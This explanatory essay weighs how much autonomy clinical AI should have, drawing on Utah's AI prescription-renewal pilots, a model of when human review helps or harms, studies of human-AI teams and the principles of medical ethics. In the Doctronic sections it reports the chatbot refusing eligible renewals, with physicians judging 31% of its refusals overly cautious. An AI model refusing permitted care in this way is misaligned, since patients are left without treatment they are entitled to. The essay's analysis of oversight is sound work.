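# How much autonomy should clinical AI have? Ethical frameworks for balancing human control and patient benefit

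## Clinical AI that acts without review, and the conflict it creates

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses information about a patient, such as a photograph of the eye or answers typed into a chat window, to produce a diagnosis, referral, prescription or dose. Most of these systems advise a clinician, who then decides, but a few act without a clinician's review. How far they should do so is a question for medical ethics as well as for engineering and law. A clinician's review can catch mistakes and keeps somebody answerable for the result, but it takes time and staff that many patients cannot count on.

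### One prescription, two arrangements

Since January 2026, patients in Utah who have no refills left on a long-term medicine, such as a blood-pressure tablet, have been able to ask a chatbot for more. The company Doctronic built the chatbot, and the state lets it operate in a pilot programme that sets aside some state rules on prescribing. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, asks about their medicines and medical history, and checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. If it finds no problems, it can renew the drug and send the order to a local pharmacy. Otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor who works for the company's telehealth service.

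In the first phase of the pilot, a physician reviews every renewal the AI recommends before it reaches a pharmacist. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and 97% of the time at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. At those rates, the AI would recommend renewing 72 of every 100 requests. The first physician would hold up six or seven of those, and about two would satisfy neither physician.

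Without the check, all 72 renewals go straight through. The man with the tablets doesn't have to wait for a review, and a doctor who would have reread an uneventful case can see someone sicker. But nobody stops the two doubtful renewals before the patients have their pills. How bad that is depends on the drug. Utah has since removed flecainide, which steadies the heart's rhythm but can also disturb it dangerously, from Doctronic's list, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The figures are uncertain because the sample was small, the reviewers worked for Doctronic, and a doctor who asks for more information has not necessarily found an error.

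It is unclear how much time patients save when the AI renews prescriptions without a doctor's check. Matt Pavelle, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fortune (2026) that a patient almost always goes from first message to waiting prescription in under 30 minutes. But the pilot was then in its first phase, with doctors checking the renewals, so his figure is little help in estimating how much time the check adds. Some patients also end up seeing a doctor with or without that check. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those refusals were overly cautious. When a reporter tried the service for Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), it refused to renew a normally eligible drug that the reporter had recently refilled, and the reporter went to a video call with a doctor.

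### Terms

AI autonomy is the extent to which a deployed system's output takes effect without a clinician approving it first. It doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is. A simple image reader whose result sends a patient to a specialist has more autonomy than a chatbot that drafts an elaborate treatment plan for a doctor to sign. A system is assistive when a clinician must consider its output before anything happens to the patient. The same product can be assistive or autonomous, depending on how it is used. Doctronic's chatbot is assistive while a physician reads each prescription renewal, and becomes autonomous once its orders go directly to the pharmacist.

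Clinicians can oversee an AI system before, while or after it acts. In prior review, often called having a human in the loop, a clinician approves each decision before it takes effect. In supervisory monitoring, or having a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can step in, as a nurse might watch a pump that adjusts its own infusion rate. In retrospective review, a clinician checks all decisions, or a sample of them, after they have taken effect.

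In a newer Utah pilot, the company Nolla Health offers AI-issued prescriptions for acne, and physician review moves from before the prescription is issued to afterwards. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a weekly sample. Later review is most useful where harm develops slowly, as with a poorly chosen acne cream, which a doctor who notices the mistake the next day can usually still correct.

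Engineers use "autonomy" to mean a machine's freedom from supervision, while bioethicists usually use it to mean a patient's right to make informed decisions about their own care. A demand to "protect autonomy" could therefore mean fewer checks on software or more say for patients. Patient self-determination is a clearer name for the second idea, and it need not shrink as AI autonomy grows. In Utah's prescribing pilots, a patient can ask for a human at any point without giving a reason, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy. That patient may have more say than one whose doctor consults an assistive system without mentioning it.

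A decision is high-stakes when it could lead to death, lasting injury or irreversible loss. This definition sets no threshold of likelihood, so it covers a good deal of ordinary medicine, including some prescription renewals, and likelihood has to be considered separately. Utah's regulators apply a similar idea when they choose what to test. They become less willing to test something as the harm from a wrong answer gets larger and harder to undo.

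### Three test cases

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness. An autonomous screening system reads a photograph taken in the clinic and returns a result at once, without an eye specialist looking at the image. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system in 2018 (Nichol, Youssef and colleagues, *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, 2026), and this kind of screening is now in clinical use.

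AI renewal of long-term prescriptions is being piloted. The AI decides whether a patient should continue a drug that a clinician has already prescribed, but it is not allowed to change the dose. Doctronic's pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

In septic shock, an infection lowers blood pressure so much that organs begin to fail. Clinicians treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that tighten the blood vessels), adjusting the doses repeatedly as the patient's condition changes. Researchers have trained software on the records of past intensive-care patients to recommend those doses, but letting it set them unsupervised remains a research idea. Utah's pilots exclude emergency care and unstable patients.

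The cases differ in how long an error stays correctable. A prescription renewal in Utah lasts 30, 60 or 90 days, which gives a pharmacist or later reviewer time to intervene, although a dangerous drug interaction could cause harm sooner. A missed case of retinopathy may be caught at the next screening, perhaps after the patient has lost some sight. A wrong vasopressor dose acts within minutes. The cases also differ in how much of the care pathway the AI controls, from first contact through testing and referral to treatment. The retinal system decides who should see a specialist and leaves treatment to people, while in septic shock the AI's output would be the treatment.

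### Marketed and deployed autonomy

Companies have often described their products as more autonomous than they are. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States between August and December 2025 about "agentic" AI, the industry's word for systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. The interviewees built health AI, fitted it into clinical workflows or used it with patients. They disagreed about what "agentic" meant, and one professor of medicine called it "kind of a buzzword".

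The interviewees agreed almost completely about autonomy. Vendors advertised systems capable of independent clinical reasoning, but the systems the interviewees knew of drafted notes, handled billing or made suggestions for a clinician to approve. One researcher described current systems as "0% autonomous". A successful assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, which deliver current through electrodes implanted in the brain, cut the clinician's time from fifteen minutes per patient to five, but the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

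The interviewees attributed this to liability and missing social arrangements as much as to technical weakness. The founder of a health AI start-up said that society has no suitable framework for letting something that is "sometimes wrong" operate where the stakes are high. If that is right, better software alone would not bring more autonomy.

Aránguiz Dias and colleagues go further and conclude that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical settings. This is wrong about clinical AI in general, since the FDA authorised autonomous retinal screening seven years before the interviews, but it is credible as an account of agentic products in late 2025. The interview questions were about agentic systems, which are newer than the narrow image readers used in eye clinics. The sample leaned towards academic medical centres and technology companies and included few frontline clinicians with little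 exposure to AI. The researchers also relied on what people told them and did not watch the systems at work.

Some of the interview material dated quickly. Doctronic's pilot went live within weeks of the last interviews. In October 2026, Utah approved three more pilots that could ultimately provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). One interviewee, a doctoral student, had doubted that anyone would want agents to "start from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a medicine", but Utah has now authorised Nolla Health's system to do this for mild acne, prescribing from a fixed menu of topical treatments.

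Permission for clinical AI to act without review has advanced further than its use. ABC News reported that in July 2026, six months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing all of Doctronic's orders, though the company expected to automate fully soon. Nolla's pilot began with prior review, and the other two pilots approved alongside it had not begun by 8 October.

### The conflict

Human control and AI autonomy conflict over whether a clinician should review the AI's output before it affects the patient. A clinician who reviews it may catch an error and can be held answerable for a case they have seen. The patient may also value having a person consider their situation, for its own sake. The American College of Physicians, which has 163,000 members, wrote to Utah's medical licensing board to urge it to preserve physician oversight in the Doctronic pilot.

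Physician review before an AI acts matters for accountability. Every AI-issued refill in Utah carries a licensed physician's name, whether the physician approved it directly or only set the protocol that the system follows. Under the second arrangement, the named physician may never have seen the case, so the signature no longer shows that a doctor reviewed it before the refill was issued.

Clinical AI that acts without waiting for a clinician's review can provide care faster and reach people whom no clinician has time to see. Medical Economics (2026) cites a projected US shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and survey data showing that new patients in major US cities wait an average of about 26 days for an appointment. The Utah Office of AI Policy estimates that up to 500,000 Utah residents lack adequate access to behavioural health care. Requiring a clinician to approve every decision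 can leave people in that position without care.

Another argument for autonomy is consistency, because clinicians vary in their judgments. In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, Utah officials reported that the physicians checking Doctronic's recommendations agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. But software can be inconsistent too. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed someone who had asked a multi-agent system which clinical trials the same patient was eligible for, and got four trials one time and none another. Autonomy can also improve accuracy when the AI is right and the reviewer would have overruled it.

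So far, the evidence for these benefits is weaker than the claims made for them. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefit, because the state had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases. A doctor was still authorising every request at that point, so the safety record reflects the combined performance of the AI and its reviewers.

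Requiring clinicians to review an AI's decisions before they take effect protects the patient whose case is being reviewed. But it can also harm that patient by delaying treatment, and other patients by leaving the clinician no time to see them. The conflict is mild when reviewers are plentiful and the decision can wait, as with most prescription renewals for patients who still have a week of tablets. It is severe in septic shock, where either a wrong dose or a late one can kill.

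Part of the dispute is factual, because trials and audits can measure how many errors reviewers catch, how many they introduce and how long patients wait. When 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for a halt to the Doctronic pilot in March 2026, they cited the risk of automatically renewing drugs with side effects or interactions, and good data could show how large that risk is. Speaking for himself, the board's chair, family physician Alan Smith, also objected that officials had in effect told the board it had no say, a complaint that data on error rates cannot resolve.

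The same disagreement extends to what patients are owed. Suppose a large trial found that removing the physician's check from routine renewals left nobody's health worse. People who valued the check only for the errors it caught would have no reason to keep it, but the result would not weaken the argument that a patient is owed a decision by a person, or at least a person who can explain the decision and answer for it. The opposite result would not settle the question in favor of review either, because proof that reviewers catch errors does not show that catching them is worth leaving other patients untreated.

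## What human review adds and what it costs

A clinician who checks an AI's output may correct a mistake, but may also change an answer that was right. Whether the check makes care safer depends on how often each happens, and on how much harm the corrections prevent and the wrong changes cause.

### A model of review

Let e be the AI's error rate, meaning the share of its outputs that are wrong. Let c be the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. The errors that survive review make up e(1 − c) of all outputs, and the new errors that the reviewer introduces make up (1 − e)w. The error rate after review is therefore:

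e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review lowers the error rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, that is, if ec is larger than (1 − e)w.

If a reviewer corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs, review lowers the error rate only when the AI is wrong more than about 7% of the time. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors. The reviewer fixes 20 of them but wrongly changes 28 or 29 of the 950 correct outputs, so the error rate rises to 5.85%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewer fixes 40 errors and introduces 27, so the rate falls to 8.7%. The break-even error rate is w/(w + c), where w is the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes and c is the share of errors the reviewer corrects.

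So a reviewer who makes a mediocre system safer can make a better one worse while working just as carefully. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, review helps only if the reviewer is more than 9 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one. The threshold rises to 19 times at a 5% error rate and 99 times at 1%. The reviewer in the example is about 13 times as likely, so their review helps at 10% but does harm at 5%. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious won't help if they then change right and wrong outputs more often in the same proportion.

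The model treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. In the 5% example, review would still prevent more harm than it causes if the average corrected error were about one and a half times as harmful as the average new one. The model also leaves out the harm delay can cause, as in septic shock.

Some treatment decisions have no agreed right answer. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a 75-year-old has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. An AI recommends a full course of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor would give none and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines don't settle which option is right, so if the doctor overrules the AI, nobody can say whether that decision is a correction or a mistake.

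The early figures from Utah's Doctronic pilot roughly fit the model. A second physician rechecked the renewals that the first had stopped. If the second was always right, the first stopped three bad renewals and six good ones for every hundred the AI recommended. On that assumption, the first physician's review caused more errors than it prevented, but delaying a good renewal for a few days usually does less harm than letting a bad one through. We can't calculate c from these figures because they don't show how many bad renewals the AI and the first physician both approved.

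### People, AI and the two together

The largest body of evidence on the question comes from outside the clinic and predates current models. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. The pooled results are in Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

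On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination did better than either alone where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to prior review.

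Vaccaro and colleagues discuss two tasks in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so for every hundred cases they introduced four more errors into the AI's answers than they fixed. When people classified photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have fixed at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred cases. The researchers hypothesize that people who knew the subject could tell which of the AI's answers to doubt, but the experiments did not test this directly.

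The pooled average is a weak guide to any particular clinic, because the participants included students and online pieceworkers as well as doctors, and results varied enormously between experiments. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 52 clinical studies, is less negative. It found that AI can improve clinicians' performance, but that the two together rarely outperform both the clinician alone and the AI alone. A team that fails to beat the AI may still equal it, in which case the patient loses only the time and money spent on the review.

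More recent trials used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in Nature Medicine, lists eight studies that compared these models with physicians. Only three of them (two by Goh and colleagues and one by McDuff and colleagues) also report results for physicians working with the AI.

| Trial | Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
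|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, six written cases, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Management decisions, five written cases, 92 physicians | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases, 20 physicians | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Critics of human review most often cite the 2024 trial, which found a striking gap of 16 points. In that trial, though, physicians could consult the chatbot but were not given its finished answer to approve or reject. Many may not have known how to use it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), a short piece in BMJ Digital Health & AI, notes that many participants in studies like these had never used an advanced generative system. In the 2025 trial, by the same group as the 2024 one, physicians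 with the AI came within a point of the AI alone.

The other five studies in the list compare AI with unaided physicians. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) tested a model on 76 real emergency-room cases. The model gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for physicians. Liévin and colleagues (2026) found that 95% of an AI's first-visit treatment plans for patients played by actors were appropriate, compared with 72% of physicians' plans. Results like these suggest that e is now often lower than a doctor's own error rate, but they contain no information about c or w.

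The value of e is not always small. A benchmark described in the same comment tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary-care doctors had referred to specialists. The worst model made recommendations with the potential for severe harm in 22.2% of cases, so a reviewer would have many to catch.

Most research on clinicians working with AI is more positive than this, partly because it tends to compare the team with the clinician alone rather than with the AI alone. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review of 140 studies published between 2015 and October 2025, found that most reported benefits for the team. But a team can outperform the clinician and still do worse than the AI, as the averages from Vaccaro and colleagues show. The studies in the scoping review also tended to measure short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues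 (2026) pooled the research on language models in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

### How reviewers go wrong

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have overruled it, lowers c. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays after showing them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced gave the correct grade 20% of the time, and the most experienced 45%.

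The most experienced group corrected 45% of the AI's errors but departed from about 18% of its correct suggestions. In the model, these rates mean that review lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong in more than 28% of cases. As a general estimate, this is too harsh on reviewers, because grading a mammogram is partly a matter of judgement and two careful readers can differ. But it shows that reviewers can suffer from automation bias and still overrule the AI too often.

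Workload probably makes automation bias worse. The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that clinicians in a rushed system have little room for careful oversight, and that the poorest hospitals and clinics have the least (summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI*, 2026). If he is right, good reviewers are least likely to be available where they would help most. He bases his argument on how clinics work and did not measure the effect.

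Wrongful overrides raise w, and giving good advice too little weight is a related failure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team at Harvard ran a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on one standard measure, but showing them its output did not improve their performance on average. The team attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's output less weight than its accuracy deserved, which it called automation neglect. The AI's advice helped most when the AI was confident and the radiologist was not, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

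Loss of skill has a slower effect. A doctor who no longer practises a task becomes a worse judge of how the AI does it, so c may fall over the years. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn cancerous. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so a change in the mix of patients could explain part of the drop.

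Deskilling counts against both human review and autonomous AI. Doctors who lose their skills become weaker reviewers, but an AI that acts alone gives them no practice at all, and somebody has to take over when it fails. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects autonomous AI to surpass doctors at much of their work, but he accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can manage without it during power cuts and cyberattacks.

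### The JAMA article

In August 2026, Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians working with or without AI in five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from the patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease.

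The authors argue that language models already match or outperform physicians at these tasks and are improving, while physicians' skills may decline. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is better than the two together. If both claims are right, keeping a clinician in or on the loop will tend to make care worse. The authors expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030.

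Two comparisons published since January 2024 tested AI systems against physicians. In 159 simulated consultations, Google's experimental system AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, compared with 37% for primary-care physicians, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did. However, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) points out, the physicians had to work without the colleagues, textbooks and internet access that doctors normally use for difficult cases.

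The second step relies on findings by Vaccaro and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, and on an analogy with chess, where computers alone had overtaken teams of computers and people by 2017. The model partly supports this reasoning, because if c and w stay fixed while e falls, review must eventually do more harm than good. Emanuel made the same point in an interview for Southwick's *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), saying that if AI is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it is more likely to introduce a mistake than to find one.

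But w can change. Reviewers who learn that a system is almost never wrong may stop overruling it, so their review does little harm or good. Such review would still cost money and cause delays, which is a reason to drop it, but not the one the JAMA article gives. The article makes an exception for radiology, arguing that AI and doctors together still work best there because AI alone has not reliably outperformed radiologists.

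Two of the authors have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a virtual primary-care company, and his father, Vinod Khosla, has invested in both Curai and OpenAI, whose models feature in much of the evidence. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* attacked the journal for publishing the piece. The financial interests are a reason to look closely at which studies the authors left out, though they do not refute the argument. According to epocrates, the authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. Yet they relied on Vaccaro and colleagues for the second step, and those experiments are older still. This is defensible because the second step is about how people respond to AI advice, and people change more slowly than models, but only if the behaviour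 carries over from hotel reviews to medicine.

### Simulated cases and real patients

Critics mostly challenged the evidence for the first step. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that the superiority of AI "remains unproven" because the studies did not examine real-world medicine. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, objected that some of the research consisted of simulations and some contradicted the authors' conclusion, according to IT Home's *A JAMA paper says AI has surpassed human doctors* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wired report. In Axios's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he also asked whether anyone with chest pain would want to be treated by a language model, a question that may fairly reflect patients' preferences but is not evidence about accuracy.

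The authors concede that most of their evidence is simulated. Emanuel told Southwick that few studies have taken place in real clinics because the rules on regulation, liability and payment hinder them. That plausibly explains why the evidence is missing, but the evidence is still needed. Emanuel also said, according to IT Home, that the article forecasts conditions four years ahead. The article is much stronger when judged as a forecast, but a forecast doesn't justify removing a reviewer today.

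The most detailed exchange was with Robert Wachter, a physician whose book on AI the JAMA article disputes. Wachter agreed that AI will often outperform doctors once someone has assembled the facts, and that doctors who intervene may hinder it. But he doubted whether AI can get those facts from patients, who often don't know which details matter. He cited an Oxford study in which laypeople who consulted a chatbot about a medical scenario did much worse than the chatbot did when given the written case directly.

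*Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026) includes a reply from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. They object that the laypeople in the Oxford study were passing on somebody else's symptoms, and so might turn "the worst headache" of a patient's life into a bad one, a mistake a real patient would not make. This is a good objection, but it also applies to their own evidence. They cite AMIE's success at drawing out complaints, which expert physicians rated favourably 97% of the time, against 50% for doctors. But AMIE was interviewing actors, who may be easier to interview than frightened patients because they know the script.

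Their best evidence is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment. A physician with access to those recommendations then saw the patient and made their own. The judges rated the AI's recommendations higher overall, which answers the objection that AI outperforms physicians only on tidy written cases.

The study is narrower than the reply suggests. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* points out that the visits were to a virtual urgent-care service and mostly concerned simple respiratory or urinary complaints. In 21% of cases, the AI's confidence was too low for it to make a recommendation, and the physicians who judged the answers were not blinded. Doctors with access to a recommendation also may not have read it, so the results may reflect doctors ignoring the AI more than checking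 it.

The physician Sumant Ranji points out in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* (2026) that most studies measure a process, such as the choice of a test, and that doing better on a process does not always make patients healthier. This problem would remain even if every study used real patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary-care clinics, where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not change how often treatment failed. The trial is one of the few studies in this dispute to measure an outcome that patients would notice, but it tested clinicians with AI, not AI alone, so it does not show that autonomous care would make no difference either.

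The JAMA article does contain some evidence from real treatment. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days under standard care. But the trial compared the AI with ordinary care by physicians, so it cannot show whether having a physician check the AI's doses would have helped or hindered treatment.

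### Making review more useful

A common proposal is to have clinicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's. In theory this prevents automation bias, because the clinician has already committed to an answer, and it keeps their skills in use. But Liu and colleagues found that, on average, clinicians gained more from AI when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, and junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. The comparison is between different studies, so other differences between them may explain the result. Forming an opinion first also takes about as long as working without AI, so it gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

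Reviewing only some of the cases looks more promising. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and marks 200 cases as uncertain, which contain 30 of the errors. The reviewer from the first example sees only those 200, fixes 12 errors and spoils about five correct outputs. The overall error rate falls from 5% to 4.3%, whereas the same reviewer would have raised it to 5.85% by checking every case. The gain depends on the errors being concentrated in the cases the AI marks as uncertain, and how to choose the cases for review is a problem for conditional autonomy.

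Rajpurkar has proposed a scheme of this kind for chest X-rays. The AI would read the cases where its confidence is high, clinicians would read the rest, and they would see the AI's advice only when they were unsure themselves. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. These showed a small average gain over the better of people or AI alone (g = 0.22), but the estimate was uncertain, ranging from a sizeable loss to a large gain (−0.42 to 0.87). Showing the reviewer an explanation of the AI's answer, or its confidence level, made no significant difference across all the experiments they analyzed.

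A second physician can settle disagreements between a doctor and the AI. Pozzi and colleagues discuss Kempt and Nagel's 2022 proposal that a doctor who disagrees with the AI should ask a colleague. In Utah, a similar step cleared about two thirds of the held-up renewals and needed a second physician in only 9% of cases. The rule lowers w, but it can't catch an error that the AI and the first doctor share. Pozzi and colleagues add that the AI and the doctor may both be partly right, so picking one over the other is sometimes the wrong way to resolve the disagreement.

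Review may also work better when the clinician edits a draft than when they accept or reject a decision. In a 2026 study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of texts about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. An estimated 85.4% of the ratings were high for AI drafts that a physician had revised, compared with 64.6% for texts by physicians alone and 53.3% for texts by AI alone. The study took place at one hospital and used invented scenarios. Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which combining people and AI did relatively better at creating content than at choosing between options.

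Reviewers might also improve with practice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments and found that most of the experiments were designed with little attention to whether people could learn from the task. Reviewers can't learn to make fewer mistaken overrides if they never find out which ones were mistaken. In a clinic, a doctor can wait months to find out, and may never learn whether refusing a patient's renewal was a mistake.

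## Weighing the four principles of medical ethics

Error rates can measure the effect of a clinician's review, but not how much catching a mistake matters compared with keeping a patient waiting. The framework clinicians know best for weighing such trade-offs comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979. Many medical courses teach its four principles.

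### From principle to decision

Beneficence is the obligation to provide benefits and to weigh them against risks and costs. Non-maleficence is the obligation to avoid causing harm. Respect for patient self-determination, which Beauchamp and Childress call respect for autonomy, protects people's capacity to decide for themselves. Justice concerns the fair distribution of benefits, risks and costs.

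Beauchamp (1994), in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, describes the four principles as firm obligations, each of which a person may set aside only when a conflicting obligation outweighs it. None ranks permanently above the rest. He and Childress draw the principles from medical tradition and from the morality they think all reasonable people share, not from a single ethical theory. This lets people with different philosophies use them, but leaves no underlying theory for resolving conflicts between them.

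Specification turns a principle into a rule for a particular situation. Beauchamp's example is a physician who both treats patients and does research on them, and so has duties to present and future patients that can conflict. One possible rule bars physicians from using their own patients in research. If that would leave everyone worse off, another rule could allow the double role as long as the physician tells patients about it and about any conflict of interest. This second rule adds a duty to disclose, which makes the two original duties easier to reconcile.

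Balancing means judging which obligation weighs more when specification has not removed the conflict. Beauchamp and Childress set conditions for letting one norm override another, and *Challenging Operations*, a paper on decision-making in humanitarian aid, lists six from their 2009 edition. There must be good reasons to favour the overriding norm, a realistic chance of achieving the aim, and no morally better alternative. The decision-maker must also infringe the other norm as little as possible, minimise the bad effects, and treat everyone affected impartially.

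For an AI that renews prescriptions, the principle of avoiding harm could become a rule that the AI must read the patient's health record before renewing without a doctor's approval. Utah's regulators considered a requirement like this in May 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes what access to records from the patient's in-person provider would add and compares this with the information US prescribers usually have when they renew a drug. If doctors often renew without the full record, the rule would hold the AI to a higher standard than doctors. It could also shut out patients who have no regular doctor, so regulators would need to consider access as well as safety.

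### The oesophagus workshops

Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used the four principles in *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* to assess how much human involvement a diagnostic pathway needs. Their example was a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The patient swallows a sponge on a string, which collects one to four million cells as it is pulled back up. An AI system then helps pathologists analyse stained slides of these cells.

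The researchers held four online workshops with 31 people. Four software developers and seven pathologists attended the first. The second included 11 representatives of professional bodies and experts in policy, law and ethics, and the third included nine patient representatives and frontline clinicians. All participants could comment on the findings in the fourth workshop. The researchers grouped the discussion into six themes and then compared these with the four principles.

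| Theme | Main principle | A point participants raised |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and potential harms | Non-maleficence | An overstretched health service may harm patients by not automating |
| Impact on human experts | Beneficence | Pathologists who see only hard cases may lose the training that easy ones provide |
| Equity and bias | Justice | Training data may leave out cell changes linked to ethnicity |
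| Transparency and oversight | Self-determination | Clinicians want to know why the AI flagged part of a slide |
| Patient information and choice | Self-determination | Patients who distrust AI may have no alternative |
| Accountability and liability | Justice and non-maleficence | Pathologists often disagree without either having made an error |

Participants broadly agreed that the AI should handle straightforward slides and pass unusual cells to a pathologist, and that a person should tell the patient about any serious result. But they reached this view before the researchers applied the principles, so the framework helped organise an answer they already had. It was most useful for drawing attention to the harm of leaving things as they are, which one participant summed up by saying, "Humans should not always stay in the loop."

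The group was small and British, and the researchers chose some members because they already knew the project. Some of the discussion is also out of date. Pathologists and ethicists suggested that AI would only be as good as the humans who train it, but AI has since outperformed physicians in several of the diagnostic comparisons published in 2025 and 2026.

*Ethics of AI in healthcare* (Gorelik, Li and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, sorted the patient-related concerns in 227 papers and found that all of them fitted under the four principles. This is good evidence that the list is comprehensive. But the study was similarly limited. It treated AI as a partner working under human oversight, not as something acting alone, and fitting every concern under a principle doesn't show which concern should prevail.

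### Six interventions for medical AI agents

In *Six Interventions for the Responsible and Ethical Implementation of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson, Voelker and colleagues (2026) try to build the principles into the AI systems. They imagine an AI agent managing the care of a 67-year-old with advanced pancreatic cancer. Two lines of treatment have failed, and the patient wants aggressive treatment whatever the odds. If the agent recommends palliative care, it puts avoiding harm above the patient's wishes. If it gives the aggressive treatment, the patient suffers severe side effects and dies. A human oncologist would face the same dilemma, so the case does not by itself show who should decide.

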